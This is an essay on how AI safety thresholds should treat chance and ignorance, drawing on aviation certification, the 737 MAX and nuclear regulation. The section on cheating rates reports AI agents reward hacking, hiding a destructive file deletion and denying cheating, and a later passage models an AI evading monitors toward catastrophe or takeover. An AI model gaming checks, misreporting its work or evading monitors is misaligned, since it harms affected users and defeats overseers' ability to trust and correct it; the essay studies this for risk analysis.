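# Should AI safety thresholds limit chance, ignorance, or both?

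## Safety limits and the two kinds of uncertainty

A safety threshold is a level of risk, or of a proxy for risk, beyond which an activity must stop, change or gain added protection. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have long written such limits as numbers. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which holds that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Such a limit specifies a harm, a unit of exposure and a number, and much of the difficulty is in saying what the number refers to.

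AI safety thresholds are newer and seldom numerical. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models undertook to set out the points at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. Their publications since then mostly describe capabilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' wording on cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold applies once a model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. Google DeepMind's applies once a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. Neither threshold includes a probability. In the paper's summary, the definitions of catastrophic risk in recent Californian and New York law specify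 the size of the harm (death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage) but not its likelihood.

The *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a risk threshold as an explicit limit on estimated risk, typically expressed as the likelihood and magnitude of harm. xAI came close to setting one in 2025. A critical post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes the company's criterion for deploying a model as "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". This limits how often the model gives a bad answer on a test, not how often harm occurs in the world. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), xAI commits to estimating the probability and severity of harm and adding a margin of security, but the passage on accepting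 risk gives no figure.

One reason for the reluctance is that the risks of frontier systems are hard to estimate. At the meeting the OECD describes, which brought AI developers together with people from aviation and nuclear power, participants pointed out that these systems are new, keep changing, and have many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people in that field began to discuss thresholds. Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) wanted thresholds to account for uncertainty, but also thought that the field lacks reliable methods for estimating the risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists how to tie criteria for acceptable risk to actual harms as an unsolved problem.

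### What "less than 1 in 10,000" leaves open

Suppose a regulator allows an AI system to operate only if its probability of causing a specified serious harm is less than 1 in 10,000 per run, where a run is one task from start to finish. A developer tests a system and reports that it complies.

A developer who says that the risk of harm is below 1 in 10,000 may mean that harm would follow in fewer than 100 of every million runs. If nobody knows the true figure and several values seem possible, the developer may mean that their average is below the limit. Others could use the same words to mean that they are 95% sure the true figure is below 1 in 10,000, or that no respectable theory of the system implies a higher one. All of these are ordinary uses of the phrase, but on the same evidence, a system can meet the limit under one and fail it under another.

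The same limit on probability can allow or forbid an action, depending on how people treat what they don't know. In an example from Lohn (2026), *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, someone is about to roll a six-sided die after seeing only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. A person who generalises from the visible faces will put the probability of a star at 1/3. A person who counts only the star they have seen will say 1/6, and a person who counts every face that could have a star will say 4/6. If a rule allowed the roll only when the probability of a star was below one half, the first two people would allow it and the third would stop it. The result is uncertain both because the roll is random and because three faces are unknown. Lohn argues that in AI risk, unlike in dice, ignorance is the main source of uncertainty.

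### Chance and ignorance

Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict how it will land, and a longer record of past tosses would not help. Chance, or aleatory uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, a dice game), is the variation in outcomes that remains even when a person has the right model and the right parameter values.

A bent coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and its owner has no reason to favour either figure. The owner knows neither the result of the next toss nor the chance of heads. Ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge), is not knowing which model, or which numbers in it, are right, and evidence can reduce it.

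On a single toss, both coins have a 50% probability of heads. For the bent coin, this is the average of its two possible biases, ½ × 20% + ½ × 80%. Suppose each coin is then tossed ten times and comes up heads eight times. The owner learns nothing new about the fair coin but can be almost certain that the bent coin favours heads at 80%, because that result is 4,096 times likelier from such a coin than from one that gives heads at 20%. The bent coin's next toss is still uncertain, with heads at about 80%, but nearly all the remaining uncertainty is chance.

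Most practical cases involve both chance and ignorance, though writers on risk disagree about how real the distinction is. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives the example of a detector that sometimes raises false alarms. Analysts may not know how often it does so, but experiments can narrow down the rate. Even with a good estimate, they cannot say whether a false alarm will come today. When ignorance makes a decision hard, it may be worth investigating before deciding, whereas the main remedy for chance is a more reliable detector. The report also cautions that more information can increase uncertainty by uncovering a source of error that nobody had recognised, so further study will not always help to meet a safety limit.

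The same distinction applies to tests of AI models. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) suggest that an evaluator who is unsure how often a model produces inaccurate information should give a range, such as "between 25% and 50%", instead of a single figure like "40%". A fair coin has a 25% chance of landing heads twice in a row and a 50% chance of landing heads in a single toss. The width of the range expresses the evaluator's ignorance. If the evaluator knew the rate exactly, the range would shrink to a point, but some of the model's answers would still be wrong.

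### A probability curve over an unknown frequency

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, described both kinds of uncertainty in one framework. They thought the old dispute over the meaning of probability arose because two schools used one word for two ideas, so they named each idea separately. "Frequency" is the result of repeated trials, including imagined ones, and "probability" is a measure of someone's state of knowledge. In these terms, the harm probability of an AI system is a frequency, the share of runs that would end in harm if the system ran forever, and people can assign probabilities to its possible values.

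Their illustration is a coin too. If the question is how probable heads is on the next toss, the answer is one number. If the question is what share of 10,000 tosses will be heads, the answer is a curve that gives the probability of each possible share. For the fair coin above, the curve is a single narrow peak, with about 95% of its area between 49% and 51%. For the bent coin it has two narrow peaks, at 20% and 80%, and almost nothing in between. With φ for the frequency and p(φ) for the height of the curve, the probability of heads on the next toss is the mean of the curve:

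P(heads on the next toss) = ∫₀¹ φ p(φ) dφ

One can calculate the single number from the curve but cannot recover the curve from the number. The bent coin's mean is 50%, even though its actual frequency is certainly not 50%.

Kaplan and Garrick drew such curves for accidents. They imagined taking the same course of action many times and counting how often an accident of a given severity occurs. Nobody has run this experiment, so the analyst assigns probabilities to its possible results. The analyst can then use the mean frequency or a percentile. For example, the analyst is 90% confident that the true frequency is no higher than the 90th percentile.

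A curve of this kind describes what somebody knows, so two people may draw different curves for the same system. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. Before he found out, he would have said that reaching in carried no risk, while people who knew about the snake would have said it was dangerous. Kaplan and Garrick held that rational observers with identical evidence must arrive at the same curve, but a developer and a regulator rarely have the same evidence.

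They also had misgivings about limits. They wrote that reducing a curve to one figure causes "a great loss of information", and they thought no risk was acceptable in isolation, only in combination with its costs and benefits and those of the alternatives. A regulator who sets a threshold goes against both pieces of advice by comparing one figure from the curve with a fixed limit, so the choice of figure matters a good deal.

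### Where ignorance comes from

Nuclear engineers divide ignorance further, into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) explain the division in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment, a calculation that lists accident sequences, estimates the frequency and consequences of each, and adds them up. The calculation already represents chance, because it is built from random events such as pump failures, while ignorance is uncertainty about whether the calculation is right.

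Parameter uncertainty is ignorance about the values of the numbers in a model. Serious component failures are rare, so there is little data on them and estimates of their rates are imprecise. AI developers face the same difficulty. If a system causes no harm in 1,000 test runs, that hardly helps them tell whether its probability of harm per run is one in a million or 1 in 10,000, because a clean record would be 99.9% likely in the first case and 90% likely in the second. Estimates about the outside world can be just as imprecise. Anterola and colleagues rely on an estimate that global cybercrime causes about 500 billion dollars of damage a year, with a 90% interval from 100 billion to a trillion.

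Model uncertainty is ignorance about what form a model should take. It arises where experts could represent something in several ways and none is clearly more correct. The NRC guidance gives the example of the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps, because engineers can model in different ways how the seals behave after a loss of cooling. For an AI system, the corresponding uncertainty might be whether it behaves the same way in use as it does in tests. Lohn cites evidence that AI models keep up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, but experts can't tell from this figure when a model would deceive at all.

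Completeness uncertainty concerns what the model leaves out. When an omission is deliberate, such as a missing earthquake analysis for a plant, the NRC lets analysts use a pessimistic calculation to show that the missing piece would not matter. Analysts cannot do this for dangers nobody has thought of, so the NRC addresses those by other means, such as safety margins. Kaplan and Garrick were more hopeful about estimating such dangers. They proposed adding a category called "other" to the list of accidents and estimating its frequency like that of any other category, using as evidence the fact that no such accident has happened yet. This works best with a long record. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes frontier AI as a field in which people cannot conceive of all the relevant events. A few uneventful years with a new kind of system are weak evidence of how often the unconceived events occur.

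The boundaries between the types are not sharp. According to the NRC guidance, changing a number in a model is sometimes little more than a subtle change in the model's form. Analysts still handle the types differently. They routinely use probability distributions for uncertain numbers, but when they are unsure which model is right, they usually pick one and check how much the result would change under another. They could instead weight each rival model by its credibility, as a few large studies have done, but this is less common. Saying that a pessimistic theory of an AI system has a 1% probability of being right assigns it such a weight.

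### Three systems under one limit

Three invented AI systems show what depends on the choice of figure. Each faces a limit of 1 in 10,000 per run, or 10⁻⁴.

System A has done the same narrow job for years, and its engineers know that its probability of causing harm is 5×10⁻⁵, or 1 in 20,000. Because they know this probability, the only uncertainty about A is chance.

System B is new. Its engineers are 99% sure of a theory that implies a harm probability of 10⁻⁶ (one in a million). They give the remaining 1% to a rival theory that implies a probability of 4×10⁻³ (1 in 250), which is forty times the limit.

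System C is also new, and there is more doubt about it. Its harm probability is 10⁻⁶ with 97% probability and 10⁻², a hundred times the limit, with 3% probability.

The average harm probability is the sum of the possible values, each multiplied by the probability that it is the true one. For B this gives 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 4×10⁻³, or about 4.1×10⁻⁵. For C it gives 0.97 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.03 × 10⁻², or about 3.0×10⁻⁴. The table lists the average with three other figures that a regulator might compare with the limit.

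| Figure compared with the limit of 10⁻⁴ | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | 5×10⁻⁵: pass | 10⁻⁶: pass | 10⁻⁶: pass |
| Average | 5×10⁻⁵: pass | 4.1×10⁻⁵: pass | 3.0×10⁻⁴: fail |
| 95th percentile | 5×10⁻⁵: pass | 10⁻⁶: pass | 10⁻⁶: pass |
| Worst theory with at least 1% probability | 5×10⁻⁵: pass | 4×10⁻³: fail | 10⁻²: fail |

Judged by the most likely value, all three systems pass, and B and C look fifty times safer than A. The rival theories don't affect this result, and wouldn't even if they predicted harm on every run, as long as the engineers still considered them less likely than the favoured theory.

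Only C fails if the limit applies to the average, which is the figure the NRC compares with many of its reactor guidelines. B has a slightly lower average than A, although there is a 1% probability that B is eighty times as dangerous as A. Nearly all of B's average comes from a theory that its engineers think is almost certainly false.

The third row shows that requiring 95% confidence can be less cautious than it sounds. The 95th percentile is the lowest value for which the engineers are at least 95% sure that the true harm probability is no higher. They are 97% sure that C's harm probability is at most one in a million, so C passes with a hundredfold margin. The dangerous theory falls entirely within the 5% that the test leaves out, so C passes however high a harm probability that theory predicts. If it predicted harm on every run, C's average would rise to 3 in 100, but its 95th percentile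 would stay at one in a million.

A percentile rule can thus be laxer than a limit on the average, but it can also be stricter. Suppose a fourth system has a 90% probability of 10⁻⁶ and a 10% probability of 5×10⁻⁴. Its average of 5.1×10⁻⁵ passes, but its 95th percentile of 5×10⁻⁴ fails. The result also depends on the confidence level the regulator requires. For example, C fails at any level above 97%, and B fails at any level above 99%.

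In the last row, B and C both fail because, for each, a theory with a probability of at least 1% puts it over the limit. How far the probability exceeds 1% does not matter, but the choice of cut-off does. B's rival theory has a probability of exactly 1%, so B would pass if the regulator ignored theories below 2%. The row also assumes that someone can supply these probabilities. When the evidence does not support one set of probabilities over others, some analysts use a set of candidate distributions, called a credal set.

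### Five positions on what to limit

People who write or criticise safety limits differ over which of these figures should count, and over whether any figure should. Five positions cover most of the ground:

- A limit on chance alone applies to the system's true harm probability, and leaves ignorance about that value to some other rule.
- A limit on the average applies to the possible harm probabilities weighted by how likely each is to be the true one, so that chance and ignorance enter a single number.
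- A two-part limit sets a maximum harm probability together with a minimum confidence that the true value lies below it.
- A limit on the worst plausible theory requires the system to stay below the maximum on every theory that the evidence leaves in serious contention.
- A rule based on failure to rule danger out requires developers to stop or add protection whenever they cannot show that a system lacks a dangerous capability or tendency, even if nobody can say how probable harm is.

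## Limiting chance alone

If the limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to chance alone, System A meets it. System B's true probability of harm is either 10⁻⁶ or 4×10⁻³. Its engineers don't yet know which, so they can't tell whether B meets the limit or exceeds it by a factor of 40. Their uncertainty may be a good reason to delay B or study it further, but on this view it is not part of B's risk.

### The case for a frequency limit

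How often a system causes harm depends on the system and on how people use it. Suppose B's engineers read a persuasive paper and lower their probability for the rival theory from 1% to 0.1%. B's average harm probability drops from 4.1×10⁻⁵ to about 5×10⁻⁶, although B is as dangerous as before. A limit on the average therefore partly regulates the engineers' opinions, and overconfident engineers can meet it more easily than careful ones.

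The frequency also determines how much harm exposed people can expect. The International Federation of Airworthiness, discussing electric air taxis, notes that people express accident rates per flight, per departure or per hour, and prefers the hourly rate because time of exposure relates best to our lives. People exposed to System A can expect about 50 harmful events in a million runs. With B they can expect about one or about 4,000, depending on which theory is right. B's average corresponds to 41 events, a total that almost certainly nobody will see.

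People can check a frequency by counting. If a developer claims that B causes harm once in a million runs, and it does so three times in the first thousand, the claim was almost certainly wrong, however sound the reasoning behind it. A degree of belief is harder to prove wrong, because if engineers gave the rival theory a 1% probability and it turns out to be true, they can say that unlikely things happen. Even with counting, a low rate is easier to refute than to confirm, since confirming it takes a very large number of trials.

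### How regulators certify an airliner

Regulators can add frequencies together, so they can set a total for a whole aircraft and divide it among its parts. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *System Design and Analysis* (2024) recounts how British regulators did this for Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight-hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Checking every hazard against a joint total proved impractical, so they assumed that an airliner's systems could fail catastrophically in at most a hundred ways, and allowed each one a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

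The FAA's Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, the current US guidance on the safety of airliner systems, gives the same figure. It sets limits on the "average probability per flight hour" of a failure, and each limit depends on how bad the effects would be. To calculate this probability, a manufacturer predicts how many times the failure will occur over the working lives of all aircraft of the type, then divides by the hours they will fly. The result is a frequency because it is an average over flights, not over rival theories.

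| Severity class | Typical effects | Limit per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, a few serious or fatal injuries | About 10⁻⁷ |
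| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

The FAA's probability limits are approximate, and it may accept a calculated value up to three times the limit for hazardous and catastrophic failures. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses the same classes and probabilities. According to the training company Sassofia (2024), the agency's guidance also gives 10⁻⁹ as the upper limit for catastrophic failures.

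Nobody can directly observe a rate of one in a billion hours, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components. They draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would lead to the accident. They multiply the probabilities of two independent failures if both must happen together, and add them if either would be enough.

One of the FAA's worked examples combines a hidden fault with a failure in flight. The hidden fault arises at a rate of 4×10⁻⁶ per hour and can persist for 1,000 hours, so the engineers take the probability that it is present on a given flight to be 4×10⁻³. The other component fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 2.5×10⁻⁷ over a 2.5-hour flight. The probability of both on one flight is 4×10⁻³ × 2.5×10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁹, or 4×10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is within the limit. The design still does not comply, because when two failures are enough to cause a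 catastrophe, the FAA also requires the probability of a hidden fault to be no more than 1 in 1,000, so that aircraft seldom fly one failure away from disaster.

Multiplying failure probabilities gives the right joint probability only if the failures are independent. If two channels each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both channels, the joint rate is at least 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the limit for catastrophic failures.

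The FAA guards against this kind of mistake by requiring that no single failure cause a catastrophe, regardless of the failure's probability. Even a part with an excellent record therefore needs a backup if its loss would destroy the aircraft. Multiple failures count as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The FAA exempts failures that any knowledgeable person would agree would not happen, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for an exemption.

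The agency also tells manufacturers to allow conservatively for imprecise failure rates, and it does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can occur. Aviation limits the frequency of failures, but several related rules exist because engineers may be wrong about that frequency.

### Design errors have no number

A pump wears out, and engineers can record how often. A mistake in the specification of a computer program is there from the first flight, in every copy. The FAA accordingly distinguishes failures from errors. Errors may cause failures, but they are not failures themselves, and manufacturers do not estimate a probability for them. (Whether software failure is a matter of chance at all is a disputed question.)

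Manufacturers instead carry out what the FAA calls development assurance, which is planned work to show with adequate confidence that they have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. They can test a simple system completely, but a complex one has too many possible states, so they must rely on disciplined development. The FAA wants that work to be more rigorous where the consequences of failure would be more severe.

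For software, the FAA recognises an industry standard called DO-178. The current edition, DO-178C, has five levels. Level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophe, and Levels B, C and D are for hazardous, major and minor effects. Level E, for software with no effect on safety, has no requirements. Developers must meet 26 objectives at Level D and 71 at Level A. At Level C, they must show that their tests exercise every statement in the program. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. No level requires them to show that the program will fail less than once in a billion hours.

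This arrangement limits chance with a number and ignorance with a process, so nobody has to invent a probability for mistakes that haven't been found. The FAA has kept the Concorde-era values because airliners have remained acceptably safe in service. But the severity class determines the numerical limit, whether a single failure is tolerable and how thoroughly developers must check the software, so an assessor who chooses the wrong class weakens all three protections.

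### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. On a flight from Jakarta in October 2018 and another from Addis Ababa in March 2019, false readings activated MCAS repeatedly and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

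Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both accident investigations, examined this reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the unwanted nose-down movement and not the sensor fault that would cause it. The test pilots therefore never faced the other warnings that the same fault sets off. The accident crews did face them, and the NTSB's chairman, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, said that they had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed they would.

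The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the guidance at the time, permitted such assumptions. The NTSB criticised the FAA for giving no clear direction on how to allow for several simultaneous alerts. The FAA still considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of crew error. If the warnings are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, analysts may assume that the crew will respond correctly, which amounts to a success probability of one.

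The classification then shaped the design. A single sensor could activate MCAS, which the single-failure rule would have forbidden if the failure had been classed as catastrophic rather than major. The numerical limit for a major failure was also ten thousand times looser. About 400 MAXs were in service when regulators grounded the type, and if each flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would log 1.2 million hours. The limit for a major failure, 10⁻⁵ per hour, would have allowed twelve unintended activations a year across the fleet, while the limit for a catastrophic failure, 10⁻⁹ per hour, would have allowed one in about 800 years. Boeing misjudged what would happen after the sensor failed, but its estimate of how often the sensor would fail could still have been correct.

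The certification process that should have caught the mistake also had gaps. An international panel of regulators reviewed it in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019), the panel found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's proposals properly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* also records that Boeing rejected the idea of an indicator light for MCAS.

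After the first crash, the FAA did estimate how often the MAX would crash. In Senate testimony, *Statement of Michael Stumo* (2020), Stumo, whose daughter died in the second crash, said that an internal FAA assessment of December 2018 had projected at least 15 more MAX crashes without a fix. The FAA did not ground the aircraft in response, and no rule required it to do so at that estimated frequency.

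A defender of frequency limits can fairly reply that the fault lay in the process rather than the numerical limit, and that people can repair a process. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of pilots' response times to them, and the 2024 guidance does so. Still, Boeing's engineers were in much the same position as System B's. They had a favoured theory, in their case about pilots, and calculated as if it were true. The weakness of limiting chance alone is that the limit doesn't specify how much weight to give the rival theory. Unless the accompanying process is good at finding wrong assumptions, the limit in practice applies to the most likely value, and B and C both pass easily on that basis.

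### A cheating rate for AI agents

AI evaluators have begun to publish frequencies of their own. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of reward hacking, in which an AI agent games the check on its work instead of doing the task properly. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times.

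These scores are frequencies. Gray Swan measured them by running the agents and counting the outcomes, which didn't require anyone to judge how plausible any theory of the models was. Someone who doubts a score can run the agents again.

However, the rate does not measure severity. In one example from Faisal, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. The rate counts a cheat like this the same as a harmless shortcut. Astra's rate of 0.8% is eighty times the limit of 1 in 10,000 set for the invented systems, but the comparison means little because that limit is for serious harm.

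The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving, and an AI classifier rated 3.4% of the reports as severe. Multiplying this share by the 0.8% rate would not give a reliable estimate of how often runs end in severe harm, because most of the reports concern kinds of misbehaviour that the 0.8% doesn't cover, users are more likely to report dramatic incidents, and nobody knows how many uneventful runs went unreported.

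An average over scenarios can also hide a high risk in one of them. An agent that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 averages 0.8%, the same as an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario. For a user whose work resembles that one scenario, the first agent is 25 times as likely to cheat. The FAA has a rule for the equivalent problem in aircraft. If a failure can happen only in a particular phase of flight, such as landing, the manufacturer may not average its risk over the whole flight.

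The rate may also change when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time once they had seen a teammate do it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. Cheating still spread after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, with 34% of agents cheating. This is similar to two aircraft components failing from a common cause, and a rate measured on isolated agents could badly understate the rate among agents that work together.

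Even the count depends on someone noticing the cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that evaluators usually rely on human inspection or AI judges, both of which can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The count also depends on the choice of tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes the general point that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it.

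Many people care about cheating rates because they might imply something about more dangerous situations. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes that view. It may well be right, but it is a theory about how models generalise. Anyone who uses a cheating rate, high or low, to predict how a model will behave when the stakes are high is relying on such a theory as well as on the count.

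### Catastrophes that have never happened

Some of the harms that people fear most from AI, such as an AI system permanently taking control from humanity, could happen only once. Critics therefore object that such an event has no observed frequency, so a limit on its frequency would restrict something nobody can measure.

The Federal Aviation Administration calls a failure "extremely improbable" when nobody expects it to occur in the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type. Most such failures never happen, but engineers can estimate their frequency by combining the rates of smaller events that do. An AI developer could try the same method. Suppose a model attempts something dangerous in one run in 1,000, monitoring misses one attempt in 100, and one missed attempt in 100 succeeds. The modelled frequency of catastrophe is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ per run.

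Insurance also offers a precedent from outside engineering. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) observes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

The reply shows that a limit on an unprecedented event can be meaningful, but not that anyone can tell whether a system meets it. Airliner components have long service records, and engineers know a good deal about which failures are independent. But in the AI example, a capable model might attempt something dangerous only when it had worked out that the monitor would miss it. The monitor would then miss nearly every attempt, and the frequency would be close to 10⁻⁵, a hundred times higher. Methods for choosing between such risk models are still immature. For *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson,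 Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed five research traditions, compared two leading approaches and held a workshop with 22 experts, which resulted in an agenda of open questions.

A modelled frequency is only as reliable as the model. B's engineers have two models whose answers differ by a factor of 4,000, and a limit on chance does not specify which to use. An insurer would have to weigh the two models against each other to quote a single price. A regulator who does the same for B gets 4.1×10⁻⁵, which is an average that reflects the engineers' uncertainty about which model is right, rather than a frequency.

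## Limiting the average over what is not known

A regulator who limits the average harm probability counts System B's risk as 4.1×10⁻⁵ and lets B run if the limit is 10⁻⁴. Neither theory of B gives that figure, but the engineers don't know which theory is right, so 4.1×10⁻⁵ is the probability they should assign to the next run ending in harm.

### From chance to belief

In 1980 the philosopher David Lewis proposed the Principal Principle, a rule for fitting beliefs to chances. People who know that an event has chance x should believe to degree x that it will happen, unless they have evidence about the outcome itself. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair should be 50% confident that a toss comes up heads, even if the previous five came up tails, unless they have already seen the result.

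The ordinary rules of probability extend the principle to cases where the chance is unknown. In those cases, the right degree of belief that the next run will cause harm is the average harm probability. An engineer is inconsistent if they give B's rival theory a 1% probability but believe the next run has only a one-in-a-million probability of causing harm, because the rival theory alone contributes 4×10⁻⁵, or 40 in a million, to that average.

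If the harm would cost a million dollars, the expected cost of one run is $50 for System A, $41 for B and $300 for C, and the limit of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to $100. B's expected cost is about $1 if the favoured theory is right and $4,000 if the rival is, but only the $41 matters to someone who has to choose a system for a single run and wants to minimise expected harm. Anyone who chooses A over B because A's risk is better understood accepts a 22% higher probability of harm.

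This reasoning also answers part of the complaint that a limit on the average regulates engineers' opinions. B's average reaches the limit when the rival theory's probability is about 2.5%. By the standard of expected harm, letting B run makes sense only if the rival theory is unlikely enough, so somebody has to judge how likely it is, openly or not. People can also check such judgments across many theories. If engineers give a 1% probability to each of several hundred theories, about one in a hundred should turn out to be true.

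Some regulators limit large accidents more strictly than a limit on expected harm would. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a Dutch nuclear limit that allows a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵ for an accident with 10 deaths but only 10⁻⁷ for one with 100 deaths. The permitted probability falls a hundredfold when deaths rise tenfold, whereas under a limit on expected deaths it would fall tenfold. Such a regulator can still average over rival theories, because the extra weight on large accidents reflects a judgement about how bad the harm is, not about how to treat ignorance.

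### Mean frequencies for nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares averages with numerical guidelines when a reactor operator asks to change the terms of its licence, for instance to test certain valves less often. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), also called Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes the method. Operators may use other methods if they can justify them.

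The guidelines apply to two frequencies. Core damage frequency is how often, per reactor-year, an accident would severely damage the fuel. Large early release frequency is how often a large amount of radioactive material would escape before emergency measures could protect people nearby. The NRC uses core damage as a stand-in for a person's risk of later dying of cancer, and large early release for the risk of dying soon after the accident. It derived the guidelines from safety goals that limit these risks to 0.1% of the other risks the public faces.

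| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Increase in large early release frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers it, normally without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers it only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 10⁻⁴ for core damage or 10⁻⁵ for large early release |
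| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Does not normally consider it |

A request has to satisfy the guidelines for both frequencies. A total core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year means, on average, one core-damage accident in 10,000 years at a single reactor, or one a century in a fleet of 100. If testing valves less often raised a plant's core damage frequency from 4.0×10⁻⁵ to 4.3×10⁻⁵, the increase would be 3×10⁻⁶, which is in the middle row. The NRC could consider the request because the total would stay below 10⁻⁴. The NRC describes the lines between the rows as "intentionally blurry" and reviews a request more closely as the results approach them.

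Operators compare means with these guidelines. Analysts give each uncertain input, such as the failure rate of a pump, a probability distribution. A computer draws one value for every input, calculates the core damage frequency, and repeats this many times. The results form a curve like Kaplan and Garrick's, and the operator reports its mean. If analysts weight rival models, the mean includes the results of those models too. They do this for earthquakes, where different hypotheses about the hazard imply different frequencies.

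Means are also convenient because they can be added. An operator can calculate the mean core damage frequency from fires, floods and earthquakes separately and sum the results. Percentiles can't be summed this way. Suppose that each of two hazards has a 4% probability of causing core damage at a rate of 10⁻³ a year, and otherwise causes almost none. The 95th percentile for each hazard is close to zero. But if the two uncertainties are independent, there is a nearly 8% probability that at least one hazard is dangerous, so the 95th percentile for the two together is 10⁻³. An operator who added the separate percentiles would get a total close to zero. US rules for burying nuclear waste also use a mean, together with other requirements.

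### What the mean leaves out

The NRC's mean accounts for less ignorance than the averages for B and C. The NRC considers the methods for uncertain parameters fairly mature and the mean adequate for handling them, but says analysts cannot treat model and completeness uncertainty as formally. Analysts therefore usually calculate the mean from a single model, even where experts disagree about which model is right.

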